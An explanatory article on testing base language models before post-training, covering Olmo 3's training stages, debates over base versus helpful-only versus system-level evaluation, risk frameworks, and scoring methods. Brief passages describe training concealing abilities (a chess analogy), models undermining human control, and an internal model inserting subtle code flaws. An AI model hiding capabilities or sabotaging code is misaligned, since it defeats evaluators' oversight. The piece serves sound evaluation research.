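# Measuring a base model before post-training, and what the result says about risk

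## From pre-training to deployment

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and developers train it in stages. In the first and usually largest stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of documents. The result is the base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, which teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Most people only use post-trained models, through products such as ChatGPT.

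Evaluators can test a base model before post-training, and the results may give an early indication of how dangerous the finished model could be. How good an indication is open to dispute, partly because a growing share of a model's capabilities comes from work done after pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more initial training.

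### One model, stage by stage

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to follow a model through every stage of its training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, did so for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, methods and test scores at each step, and the institute released the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training.

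Pre-training for the larger version used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the network learns a good deal of grammar, fact and technique, since these all help it predict the next token. The run took just over six weeks on up to 1,024 specialised chips, while frontier pre-training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

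Mid-training is a late stage of pre-training in which the network still predicts the next token, but on selected text. For Olmo 3, the team chose 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and added instructions with responses and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning that leads to an answer). They ran this stage twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. A last step, on another 100 billion tokens, increased the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The table below shows how the scores of the 32-billion-parameter version changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the other two columns each average several tests.

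| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main pre-training run | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
| After mid-training (two runs averaged) | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| After the long-context step | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

Each mid-training run added less than 2% to the text the model had already been trained on, and the mathematics score rose by 21 points. The score then fell by 8 points during the long-context step.

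Post-training starts with imitation. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the team assembled about 2.25 million examples, each a request paired with a good response. Other models, such as DeepSeek R1, generated much of the reasoning in these examples. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, describes two distinctive features of this step: special markers separate the request from the response, and only errors in the response count towards the training signal. Because the text after the response marker always fulfils the request, the marker comes to signal that a successful response should follow.

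Preference training comes next. Each example contains a better and a worse response to the same request, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without example answers to imitate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the whole training pipeline on a small scale with chess. Its models first learned to predict moves in human games, then imitated synthetic lines of analysis, then practised on puzzles with known solutions. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move the model chose matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on the quality of the analysis leading up to the moves. The training procedure compares several attempts at the same puzzle and makes the more successful ones more likely. For a language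 model, the automatic check may be a program that compares a final number with the correct one, or a set of tests that a piece of code has to pass.

On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 66.2 after imitation, 70.7 after preference training and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days, and the score rose to 78.1. But on PopQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 37.0 after preference training to 30.9 at the end. Researchers have not settled whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already had.

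The weights by themselves can only turn text into more text. To let a model act, developers wrap it in software called a scaffold. When the model's output contains a request to run a program or open a web page, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the running text and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times in one task. The model and the software around it together form a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A system can do things its model cannot do alone, and it can also block things the model would do, for instance by filtering harmful requests.

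A developer may deploy a system internally, for its own staff, or externally, for customers and the public. Outsiders usually know little about internal use. A developer may also release the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them and users can remove safeguards more easily. The Olmo 3 download includes the base model. Other developers withhold theirs. Qwen 3 32B, one of the models Ettinger and colleagues compared with their own, has no public base model, so outsiders can test only the tuned version.

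### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Suppose a tester types, "What is the boiling point of water at the top of Mount Everest?" On the web, questions like this often appear in lists of exercises, so a base model may well continue with a similar question about Denver. A tuned model would reply that water boils there at roughly 70 °C. Both models may have this fact stored in their weights. If the tester first writes out a few similar questions with their answers, the base model will probably give the temperature too, because an answer is now the most likely continuation.

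A model's ability is what someone can get it to do through elicitation, which means using suitable prompting, tuning or tools. Its tendency is what it does, and how often, without elicitation. Post-training often changes the tendency a great deal, but a tuned model that declines to explain the synthesis of a nerve agent may retain as much knowledge of the chemistry as it had before. The distinction matters for risk because a determined misuser will use elicitation, whereas an accident depends more on what the model does without it.

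A test score can reflect the format of a model's output as well as its ability. While choosing their mid-training data, Ettinger and colleagues did small trial runs on instruction examples with and without the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the version without markers scored 49.43 and the version with them scored 0. When they kept the same layout but wrote it in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The models trained with markers had started to print them in their output, and the software that extracts the final answer usually failed as a result. These models could probably still do the arithmetic, so the zero was a badly misleading measure of their ability.

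Chan and colleagues raise a more general version of this worry. Pre-training rewards likely continuations, and a likely continuation can be a wrong answer. Textbooks contain deliberate mistakes, and Chan and colleagues found examples in an open pre-training corpus, including a demonstration of a common error in supply-and-demand reasoning. A base model prompted with "Question" and "Answer" may therefore give a false answer and then explain why it is false. They argue that we cannot treat a base model's output as a genuine attempt to be correct, or assume that findings about base models carry over to tuned ones. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, describe a related "generation gap", in which base models generally cannot respond to open-ended requests the way a user would want.

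The argument is stronger for failures than for successes. A base model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge or merely because it produced an unlucky continuation, and both cases get the same score. But if a base model reliably writes working code to break into a server, it hardly matters for the risk whether the model was attempting anything.

### The base measurement

The base measurement is a base model's recorded test results, which evaluators use as the reference point for later versions. One part covers general ability, such as knowledge, mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. The other covers hazardous domains, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems, where skill could help somebody do serious harm.

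Developers routinely publish general capability scores for open base models, because they need those scores to choose their training data. They don't routinely publish results on dangerous capabilities. The main results table for Olmo 3 Base has about forty tests, including several on medicine and science, but none on weapons or cyberattacks. General scores can't replace such tests, although the two overlap, since a model that knows little biology is unlikely to be much help with a pathogen.

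A base model's score is a useful reference point only if the later test resembles the earlier one. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Olmo 3 Base 32B scored 43.8, and the same model scored 95.6 after imitation training. Post-training explains only part of this 52-point gap, because the two tests used different prompts and the second allowed up to 32,768 tokens of output, most of which a reasoning model can use to work through a problem before answering. The record therefore has to include the prompts and settings, as well as the exact checkpoint tested.

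### Where the base ends

That last requirement is awkward because developers do not agree on where pre-training stops. Ettinger and colleagues give the name "Olmo 3 Base" to the checkpoint after the main run, mid-training and the long-context extension. If they had given it to the checkpoint after the main run, the 32-billion-parameter base model would have scored 48.4 in mathematics instead of 61.4.

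Mid-training is the main source of the trouble. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it loosely for any phase between two others, usually on more specialised data and typically shorter than pre-training but longer than fine-tuning. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, treat it as part of pre-training, in which the data shifts gradually over three phases towards mathematics, code and science. Their data also included about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text that other software had rephrased, some of it into question-and-answer pairs, so a base model can train on text written as answers well before any separately named stage.

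Mid-training data increasingly resembles post-training data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that instruction data is becoming more common in mid-training and calls the use of reasoning data a trend. The Olmo 3 trials show why. With the total amount of text held constant, a model trained on a mix that included instructions and thinking traces outscored one trained without them on every group of base-model tests, and by 5.6 points in mathematics. Some of those traces came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which had already been post-trained, so the resulting "base" model had learned to imitate the output of another company's post-trained models.

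Developers differ in how much chat formatting they keep in mid-training data. Ettinger and colleagues removed the chat markers and layout from theirs after the experiment with GSM8K. *EngGPT2* (2026), by contrast, describes a mid-training set drawn from public post-training and reasoning collections and converted entirely to the project's own chat format. A checkpoint saved after that stage has been trained on both the content and the form of conversations, and it will probably answer questions more readily than a base model of a few years ago. This kind of mid-training also weakens the argument of Chan and colleagues, who define base models as those trained only on unlabelled text. Olmo 3 Base does not fit that definition, and neither would many of its contemporaries.

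The order of the steps also varies. The developers of GLM 4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, lengthened its context only after imitation training, so testing its base on long documents would have missed an ability added later, in a step most other teams treat as part of pre-training. A base can also be an average of several checkpoints or training runs. The final Olmo 3 Base 32B averages the last three checkpoints of the long-context step, which started from an average of two mid-training runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter predecessor that averages three late runs.

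One base can also lead to several products. The Olmo team made three from theirs: Think, which reasons at length before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly and calls tools; and RL-Zero, a research version that skips imitation and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base. All three share the same base measurement, but each differs from the base by a different amount.

Finally, a developer may resume pre-training or replace the base model after others have tested it. LLM360, another open project, uploaded an updated pre-training checkpoint of its K2-V2 model in January 2026, and Ettinger and colleagues had to redo their comparison with it. Scores can also differ widely between checkpoints that share a model name. The 8-billion-parameter version of Marin, an open model from Stanford, scored 11.2 on the mathematics tests at 11.1 trillion tokens and 40.5 at the next named checkpoint,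 1.3 trillion tokens later and still before any post-training.

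## Three views of what a base-model test is worth

Even after a developer has decided which checkpoint counts as the base model and recorded its scores, people disagree about how much those scores show about danger. Some safety researchers think evaluators should always test the base model, because later training can hide what it learned. Others would rather test a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, and try as hard as they can to draw out its abilities. A third group starts from the people, tools and safeguards around a model, and doubts that a score for the model alone can establish the risk.

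Some risk assessments don't test base models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), one of the larger public assessments, covers only tuned models, 18 of them from seven developers.

### Testing the base model itself

Every product built on a base model starts from the same weights. If the base model has learned something dangerous, each product may have it too, and anyone who downloads or steals the weights can try to elicit it. Tests of one finished product can miss the danger. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, warned that tests run at the end of a long development process probably reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has tuned the finished model for safety.

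A chess example illustrates the worry about hidden abilities. Suppose a program already plays well, and its trainers start rewarding it for making them work hard to win and punishing it for beating them. Afterwards it nearly always loses, so a rating based on its results would be much lower than before. But losing narrowly takes skill, because the program has to recognise a winning line to avoid it, and the training may even have made it a better player.

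A test before this training would have detected the strength the program already had, but not any strength that the training added and concealed at the same time. People who use the analogy to argue for base testing admit they have no good answer to this problem.

Preference training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. If the tuned model does badly on questions about weapons, the evaluator cannot tell from the score whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned not to show it. A base model has had no such training, so refusals are less likely to distort its score.

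Another argument for testing the base model is that a skill may show best in the format the model learned it from. Chess databases usually record games in PGN, a plain-text notation that lists the moves in order. A model that learned chess from these records will probably play best when the prompt is an unfinished record and it supplies the next move. If a user describes the position in a chat and asks for advice, the model has to apply the skill to a different kind of text. Advocates of base testing expect other abilities learned mainly in pre-training to depend on format in the same way.

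Some abilities may be hard to find except by using the base model. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology researcher, reportedly tried to use GPT-4's base model as a writing assistant, and the character it produced kept insisting that it was Drexler. A well-known Haskell programmer reportedly gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after a couple of rounds it generated a link to her drafts repository that included her name. The model had apparently identified the writer from the text alone. This ability could help someone expose anonymous authors, and a set of exam questions would not reveal it. These are anecdotes, though, and they don't show that a tuned model would fail to do the same.

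The argument from format is also weaker for recent base models, because mid-training has often made them familiar with requests and answers.

### Testing a tuned model that does not refuse

The chess program lost because its trainers rewarded it for losing. For most of the abilities that matter to risk, developers don't reward failure. They want to sell models that write good software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks, so their post-training is more like rewarding the program for winning. Much of the skill in a cyberattack is ordinary skill with software, and a tuned model will usually have more of that skill than its base model.

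Shanghai AI Lab's general capability scores show how much two models tuned from the same base can differ. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32b-instruct and QwQ-32b both come from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base, but QwQ also had training in long reasoning. QwQ scored 70.0 on the 2024 AIME, against 23.3 for the instruct version, and 35.2 against 7.2 on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. It did worse on GAIA, which involves web research and file handling, scoring 8.5 against 13.3. An evaluator could not have learned from a measurement of the shared base which model would be better at which tasks.

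Weapons and crime are a harder case, because there a tuned model may well refuse or make little effort. Critics of base testing accept this but think a little more tuning would probably fix it. They would therefore test a helpful-only model, a version trained to do whatever the user asks as well as it can, with no safety restrictions. In the chess example, this is like retraining the program to win. Its results would then reflect its original strength and also any strength it gained while learning to lose, which a base test would miss.

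Base models are also poor at long, open-ended tasks. Evaluators usually put worked examples in a base model's prompt, as RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains, and a few of these may be enough for an arithmetic problem. They help much less with a task of several hundred steps, where the model has to notice its own mistakes and change its approach. After a mistake, a base model may continue the text as the record of a failed attempt. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried GPT-4's base model in its scaffold, the model performed poorly. It might have done better with prompts designed for base models, but advocates of helpful-only testing doubt that prompting alone would close the gap.

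The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a formal version of this approach in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, called the maximal capability evaluation. The aim is to estimate the most that a model could contribute to some harm, so that the developer knows which safeguards the model needs. Evaluators can use every available method, including further tuning, careful prompting and scaffolds. They usually test the model after it has learned to follow instructions and before anyone adds safeguards, because that is when it is most capable. A test of the base model would therefore come too early to find the maximum.

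The Forum treats two other kinds of test separately. Safeguard evaluations measure how much harmful ability users can still reach with protections in place, mostly by trying different prompts. Uplift studies compare how people perform with and without the model. In the Forum's example, two groups attempt steps in a protocol for making a pathogen, one with a frontier model and the other with only web search.

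"Maximal" refers to the most a particular attacker could get out of the model, not the most anyone could with unlimited resources. The Forum recommends starting from a specific threat model, such as someone who abuses a paid service, or someone who steals the weights but lacks the data and computing power for much tuning. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses elicitation experiments to compare attackers with different technical ability, subject expertise and access to computing power. This keeps the test realistic, but the resulting upper bound applies only to the attacker in question. A thief with a large tuning budget might get more out of the same weights.

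The bound also depends on what evaluators know how to do at the time. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning could significantly improve its performance. Shevlane and colleagues call this a capability overhang, meaning that the model had an ability the research community did not know about. Neither a maximal evaluation of GPT-3 in its first months nor a test of its base model would have revealed this ability.

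A helpful-only model is also a hazard. Some advocates of base testing agree that it would score higher than the base, perhaps much higher, and are uneasy about anyone training it for that reason. Shevlane and colleagues share part of this concern. They distinguish using off-the-shelf methods from doing original research to make a model more dangerous, and compare the latter to gain-of-function research in virology. They add that evaluators need to be careful about what they publish, because elicitation techniques could help a bad actor who has a similar model. These worries are good reasons for strict security, but they are little reason to think a base test could replace a helpful-only one.

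### Judging the system in use

Even a perfect measure of a model's abilities would not show who uses it or under what conditions. The framework behind the Shanghai assessment tries to account for both. Shanghai AI Lab wrote it with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) presents it as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Assessors who use it consider the deployment environment (the conditions and resources around the model), the threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model can do to contribute to the harm).

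The lab describes several environments for cyberattacks. In one, criminals rent servers from hosts that ignore complaints and hide their traffic with anonymising tools. In another, an attacker controls a network of more than 50 machines in different places. A third is a state operation with a private store of "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. The threat sources range from attackers who want to automate cheap, large-scale attacks to state-sponsored groups that strike several strategic targets at once. The help a given model provides could range from modest to serious, depending on the combination of environment and threat source.

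The lab's capture-the-flag experiment applies the analysis on a small scale. The model had to break into a server and find a hidden string of text. It worked in an isolated software container with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and it could use the internet and install more software. The model repeatedly observed the state of the machine, took an action and updated its record of what had happened. The experiment assumed that the threat came from a malicious user with some knowledge who wanted to exploit known vulnerabilities more efficiently. The results therefore apply to a model with those tools in that setting.

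Capability enters the analysis as a combined score, of which half comes from general tests and half from tests specific to the domain. To put the tests on one scale, the lab rescales each of them from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the 18 models scored between 72.0 and 98.2. GPT-4o scored 93.9, which is rescaled to 0.84. On the 2024 AIME, scores ranged from 6.7 to 86.7, and GPT-4o's 20.0 is rescaled to 0.17. The lab then averages the results within each half. This method is reasonable for ranking models but poor for defining a danger threshold, because adding a stronger model to the comparison can lower the other models' scores even if their abilities haven't changed.

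The same weights can score very differently under different settings. Qwen-3-32b can reason at length before answering or answer almost at once. On the AIME, it scored 76.7 with reasoning on and 33.3 with it off. On GAIA, it did worse with reasoning on, scoring 26.1 compared with 33.9. Anyone assessing what this model can do has to specify how people will run it.

The web page for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists four domains of risk, which differ by source. Misuse comes from outside attackers, and accidents come from operators' errors or the model's misjudgments. Loss of control comes from the model's own tendency to undermine human control, and systemic risks come from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it. Measuring a base model is most useful for assessing misuse, where an attacker with bad intentions draws on the model's abilities. It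 is much less informative about loss of control, because post-training can change a model's tendencies a great deal.

The lab uses this analysis to set "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark intolerable outcomes. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone and suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and the developer would have to suspend work on a model in the red zone or withhold it. In July 2025, the lab reported that no model had crossed a red line and that none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out from the test scores that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it said that firmer claims would require detailed threat modelling. These verdicts are of limited use now because developers have since released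 much stronger models.

A system can also change after deployment without further training. Shanghai AI Lab's updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines the "mis-evolution" of agents that expand their own memory and toolsets as they work. Such an agent may acquire new abilities or undesirable behaviors while its weights stay the same, so retesting the weights would not detect the change.

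The Frontier Model Forum recommends maximal capability evaluations but does not consider them sufficient either. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises developers to evaluate systems as well as models, because a system with safeguards behaves differently from the model alone.

But relying too heavily on context is risky because the context can change. Someone may steal the weights, remove the safeguards or connect the model to new tools. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (pursues aims its developers did not intend). They also argue that a sufficiently dangerous model could pose risks even in an application that seems harmless. The analysis of environments and threat sources is most convincing when the developer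 can control them, while this worst-case rule makes more sense for weights that anyone can download.

### Combining the tests in stages

A developer can use more than one of these approaches. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a sequence of evaluations that starts before a model exists and continues after its release. Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models from earlier runs and preparatory experiments, and tries to forecast what the new run will produce. During the run, it tests for dangerous abilities at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, it can investigate the cause, change the data or methods, train a smaller model instead, or pause.

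Before deployment, the developer decides whether the model is safe to release and with which protections. The proposal includes testing the model at this stage with and without additions such as tools and filters. Shevlane and colleagues extend this step to internal use, because a model that helps a company's engineers could insert subtle flaws into their code. After release, the developer monitors what happens, designs new tests in response and re-evaluates the model before any update that could increase the risk. If the update is large enough, the model goes through the whole process again.

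Tests of base checkpoints give early warning, tests of a helpful-only model then estimate how much worse things could get, and tests of the system help the developer decide whether to release it. A worrying base result can also give the developer reason to tighten security and prepare more demanding tests while there is still time.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest judging the size of an update by the amount of extra training, as a percentage of the original, or by the improvement on important benchmarks. These measures can give very different results, which makes it hard to decide what counts as a large update. Olmo 3's short mid-training stage, for example, brought a large gain in mathematics, but a developer who looked only at the amount of training would have called it a minor change.

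Running every evaluation at every stage is also expensive. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), evaluations vary greatly in the resources they need and the strength of their evidence, and developers choose among them based partly on their resources, the abilities they expect and the planned deployment. Someone still has to decide whether a reassuring base-model score justifies skipping an expensive later test. If the score is alarming, the developer may have to stop work before anyone has seen the finished model.

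### What the disagreement turns on

Four questions largely determine how much weight a base measurement can bear.

- Are tests of base models valid? The Frontier Model Forum counts proper elicitation and appropriate baselines among the things an assessment needs to produce valid findings. If a base model often fails because of the prompt's format, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.
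- Does post-training create abilities, or does it bring out existing ones? If it only brings them out, a sufficiently thorough test of the base could in principle find whatever the finished model will be able to do. If it creates them, no amount of effort at the base stage would be enough.
- Can anyone forecast or bound the gains? New abilities would matter less if evaluators knew roughly how large the improvement would be, because they could add a safety margin to the base score. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments may offer a cheap way to predict future capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues are more cautious about forecasts from smaller models, since some abilities appear only at greater scale.
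- Can testing wait until training is finished? If harm could come only from a public release, a developer would lose little by waiting for the finished system. The case for testing earlier is stronger if staff already use unfinished versions, if a thief could take the weights during training, or if the results might persuade the developer to stop the run.

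## How general ability is measured in a base model

A base model only continues text, so the validity of a test depends first on how evaluators get a score from it. They can measure how well the model predicts a chosen text, compare the probabilities it assigns to several possible answers, or have it write an answer and grade it. Developers routinely use all three methods to test knowledge, mathematics and coding, and evaluators can also use them for hazardous subjects.

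### Predicting a chosen text

Validation loss measures how well the model does its pre-training task, predicting the next token, on text kept out of the training data. Evaluators run the model over this text and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over all the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that gave each a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39. Some developers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in the second case.

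Loss per token is hard to compare across models because developers divide text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions over the same text, and each prediction is harder. Bits per byte avoids the problem by dividing by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the whole text) ÷ number of bytes in the text

In ordinary English text, each letter or space takes up one byte. If a model gives a probability of 1/4 to the continuation " iron", with its leading space, that comes to 2 bits over 5 bytes, or 0.4 bits per byte, where lower is better.

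Evaluators can choose text on the subject they want to measure. The Frontier Model Forum lists perplexity on scientific, technical or other specialised texts as a way to follow a model's progress during training, before ordinary tests become usable. Private text is also useful because it is unlikely to be in anyone's training data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares three of the company's base models on internal documents, proprietary code and academic material, and the newest had the lowest bits per byte on every set. Outsiders can't repeat this test. DeepSeek also couldn't run it on competitors' models that are available only as online services, because those services don't provide the probabilities the test requires.

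A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score on other tests. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two small models that Vollmer built alone. After the main pre-training run, Vollmer trained the smaller one on another 18 billion tokens of long documents. Its loss on held-out text of ordinary length improved from 1.703 to 1.665, but its MMLU score fell from 50.9 to 38.5. The larger model went through the same step and lost only 1.5 points on MMLU. This is one result from one small project, and the cause is unclear. The smaller model may have forgotten facts or become worse at handling multiple-choice questions.

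### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests are the most common kind for base models, partly because the model doesn't have to write anything. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard for running them. One example in the paper is a school science question about the main material in Earth's core, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

Evaluators can score a multiple-choice question by letter. The prompt lists the four options as A to D and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator looks up the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer.

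Evaluators can also score the model by the full text of each answer. In this version, often called the cloze form, the prompt contains the question but no list of options. The evaluator puts "basalt" after "Answer:" and calculates its probability, then does the same for the other three answers. This is closer to what a base model does in training, but it doesn't work for an option like "none of the above", which only makes sense if the prompt lists the other options.

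Full-text scoring also needs a correction for length, because every extra token lowers the probability of an answer. Suppose the correct answer to another question is "a solar eclipse" and a wrong one is "night", and the model gives them log-probabilities of −6 and −4. Without a correction, the wrong answer scores higher. Dividing each log-probability by the number of characters in the answer gives −0.4 for "a solar eclipse" (15 characters) and −0.8 for "night" (5 characters), so the correct answer scores higher.

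Some developers divide by the number of tokens instead. Another method corrects for unusual wording. "Whirlpool bath" is a much rarer phrase than "bathtub", so a model may give it a low probability even when it fits the question better. The evaluator therefore divides the phrase's probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, which shows how much the question raised the phrase's probability. Gu and colleagues tried four methods, including no correction, on 15 base models. No method was best for every test, but the one they recommended for each test was usually within a percentage point of the best.

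The choice between scoring by letter and scoring by full text matters far more. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU in both forms throughout its training. Its letter scores were no better than random guessing until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, although its full-text scores had been rising well before then. The letter scores then overtook the full-text scores. Full-text scoring can seriously underestimate a strong model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 by letter and 69.0 by full text. Their proposed standard is to run both forms on every model and keep the better result.

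### Worked examples in the prompt

Evaluators call the worked examples in a base model's prompt "shots". A five-shot prompt contains five questions with their answers, all in the same layout, followed by a sixth question with the answer left blank. For mathematics, the examples usually include the working, which leads the model to write out its own.

The examples can bias the result. If the answer to four of the five examples is A, the model may lean towards A on the question that follows. Gu and colleagues chose a fixed set of five by hand for each test, checked their quality and balanced how often each letter was correct. They stopped at five because earlier research had found that more examples generally make little difference.

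A base model may keep generating text after it answers a question, such as another question. When Ettinger and colleagues tried chat-style tests on base models, they used a plain "Question" and "Answer" layout and set the software to cut off the output at certain strings of text.

### Sampled answers to mathematics and code problems

For mathematics and code, evaluators usually have the model write a solution, which they then check automatically, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues graded 17.2 million pieces of code this way while developing Olmo 3.

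The software that runs the model normally picks each token at random, favouring more likely tokens, so two attempts at the same problem can differ. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours those tokens. Low temperatures tend to help when the model has only one attempt, while higher ones make repeated attempts more varied. Ettinger and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on five models and chose 0.6 as a reasonable compromise.

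Because the attempts vary, evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they generate n attempts at a problem and count the c that succeed. They then work out what would happen if they drew k of those n attempts at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only failures. The probability of drawing no success is the second number divided by the first, so

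pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

With 100 attempts and 5 successes, pass@1 is 1 − 95/100, or 0.05, and pass@10 is 1 − C(95, 10)/C(100, 10), or about 0.42. A simpler estimate of pass@10, 1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰, gives about 0.40. This estimate is too low on average, especially when the total number of attempts is small. Evaluators calculate pass@k for each problem and then average over the whole test.

Two very different models can have the same average score. One might solve every problem in a test on 5% of its attempts, while another might always solve 5% of the problems and never solve the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.05, but with ten attempts at each problem, the first would solve about 40% of the problems and the second still only 5%. An evaluator who reports only pass@1 would miss much of what the first model can do. How much the extra attempts help a misuser depends on whether they can tell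 which one worked, which is easy for someone trying to break into a server and much harder for someone following a laboratory protocol.

Where a test allowed it, Ettinger and colleagues set k in pass@k to 16, the number of attempts per problem in their reinforcement learning. They had noticed that pass@16 was a rough upper limit on how much that training could improve the score.

### A suite of tests and a table of results

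Single tests are unreliable, so developers combine them into suites. Ettinger and colleagues built OlmoBaseEval, a suite of 43 tasks for base models. They collected about 23,000 test results from 70 open-weight models and grouped tasks on which the models ranked in a similar order. They then moved a few tasks by hand so that each group had one format. The final groups are science and technology multiple choice, other multiple choice, short written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code.

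The grouping also showed that tests with short written answers ranked models much as full-text multiple-choice tests did, and that both ranked them differently from tests scored by letter. A model's rank can therefore depend on the format of the questions as well as their subject.

The suite's "easy" part is for small experimental models and measures bits per byte on correct answers. The "main" part is for larger models and uses multiple-choice questions and sampled answers. A third part contains four tests that the team ran on Olmo 3 only after development was over.

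The results in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* are typical of what a developer of a large open model publishes in 2026. DeepSeek tested three of its base models with the same internal software and settings, and the table below shows a selection of the results. SimpleQA Verified tests factual recall, MGSM tests school arithmetic in several languages, and LongBench-V2 tests the handling of long documents.

| Test | Worked examples | V4-Flash Base | V4-Pro Base | V4.1-Flash Base |
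|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 25 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| MATH | 4 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| MGSM | 8 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| LongBench-V2 | 1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

DeepSeek describes the newest model as fully on par with its predecessors, although it has only about a third of V4-Pro's parameters. That description is fair for MMLU-Pro and code, but it overstates the model's factual recall, where it is 13 points behind V4-Pro, and its multilingual arithmetic, where it is behind both older models. The separate scores are more useful for a risk assessment than an overall verdict, because a threat may depend on one ability much more than on the others.

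### Sensitivity to format

Before 2024, developers usually scored ARC-Challenge by the full text of each answer, but some then switched to scoring by answer letter without changing the name of the test. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B, 60.2 and 78.6, both labelled "25-shot ARC-Challenge". The change also affected comparisons between models. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored 59.4 and 60.2 on a public leaderboard that used full text, but they were 11 points apart in the developer's own results, which were scored by letter.

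Scoring written answers can produce even larger errors. CoQA is a reading test in which the model writes a short answer and software checks it against a list of acceptable ones, which is often incomplete, so a correct answer in different words may count as wrong. Ettinger and colleagues made a multiple-choice version of the same questions by having another model write plausible wrong answers. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 12.4 on the written version and 95.8 on the multiple-choice version. Apertus 70B, a fully open model, scored 72.8 and 87.5. The written scores alone would suggest that Apertus was far better at reading.

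In the same set of results, the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 scored 0.0 on HumanEval, which uses Python, but 22.3 on a version translated into other programming languages. It also scored 48.5 on MBPP, another test of basic programming. A model with those two scores can almost certainly solve some HumanEval problems, so the zero probably comes from a problem with the format.

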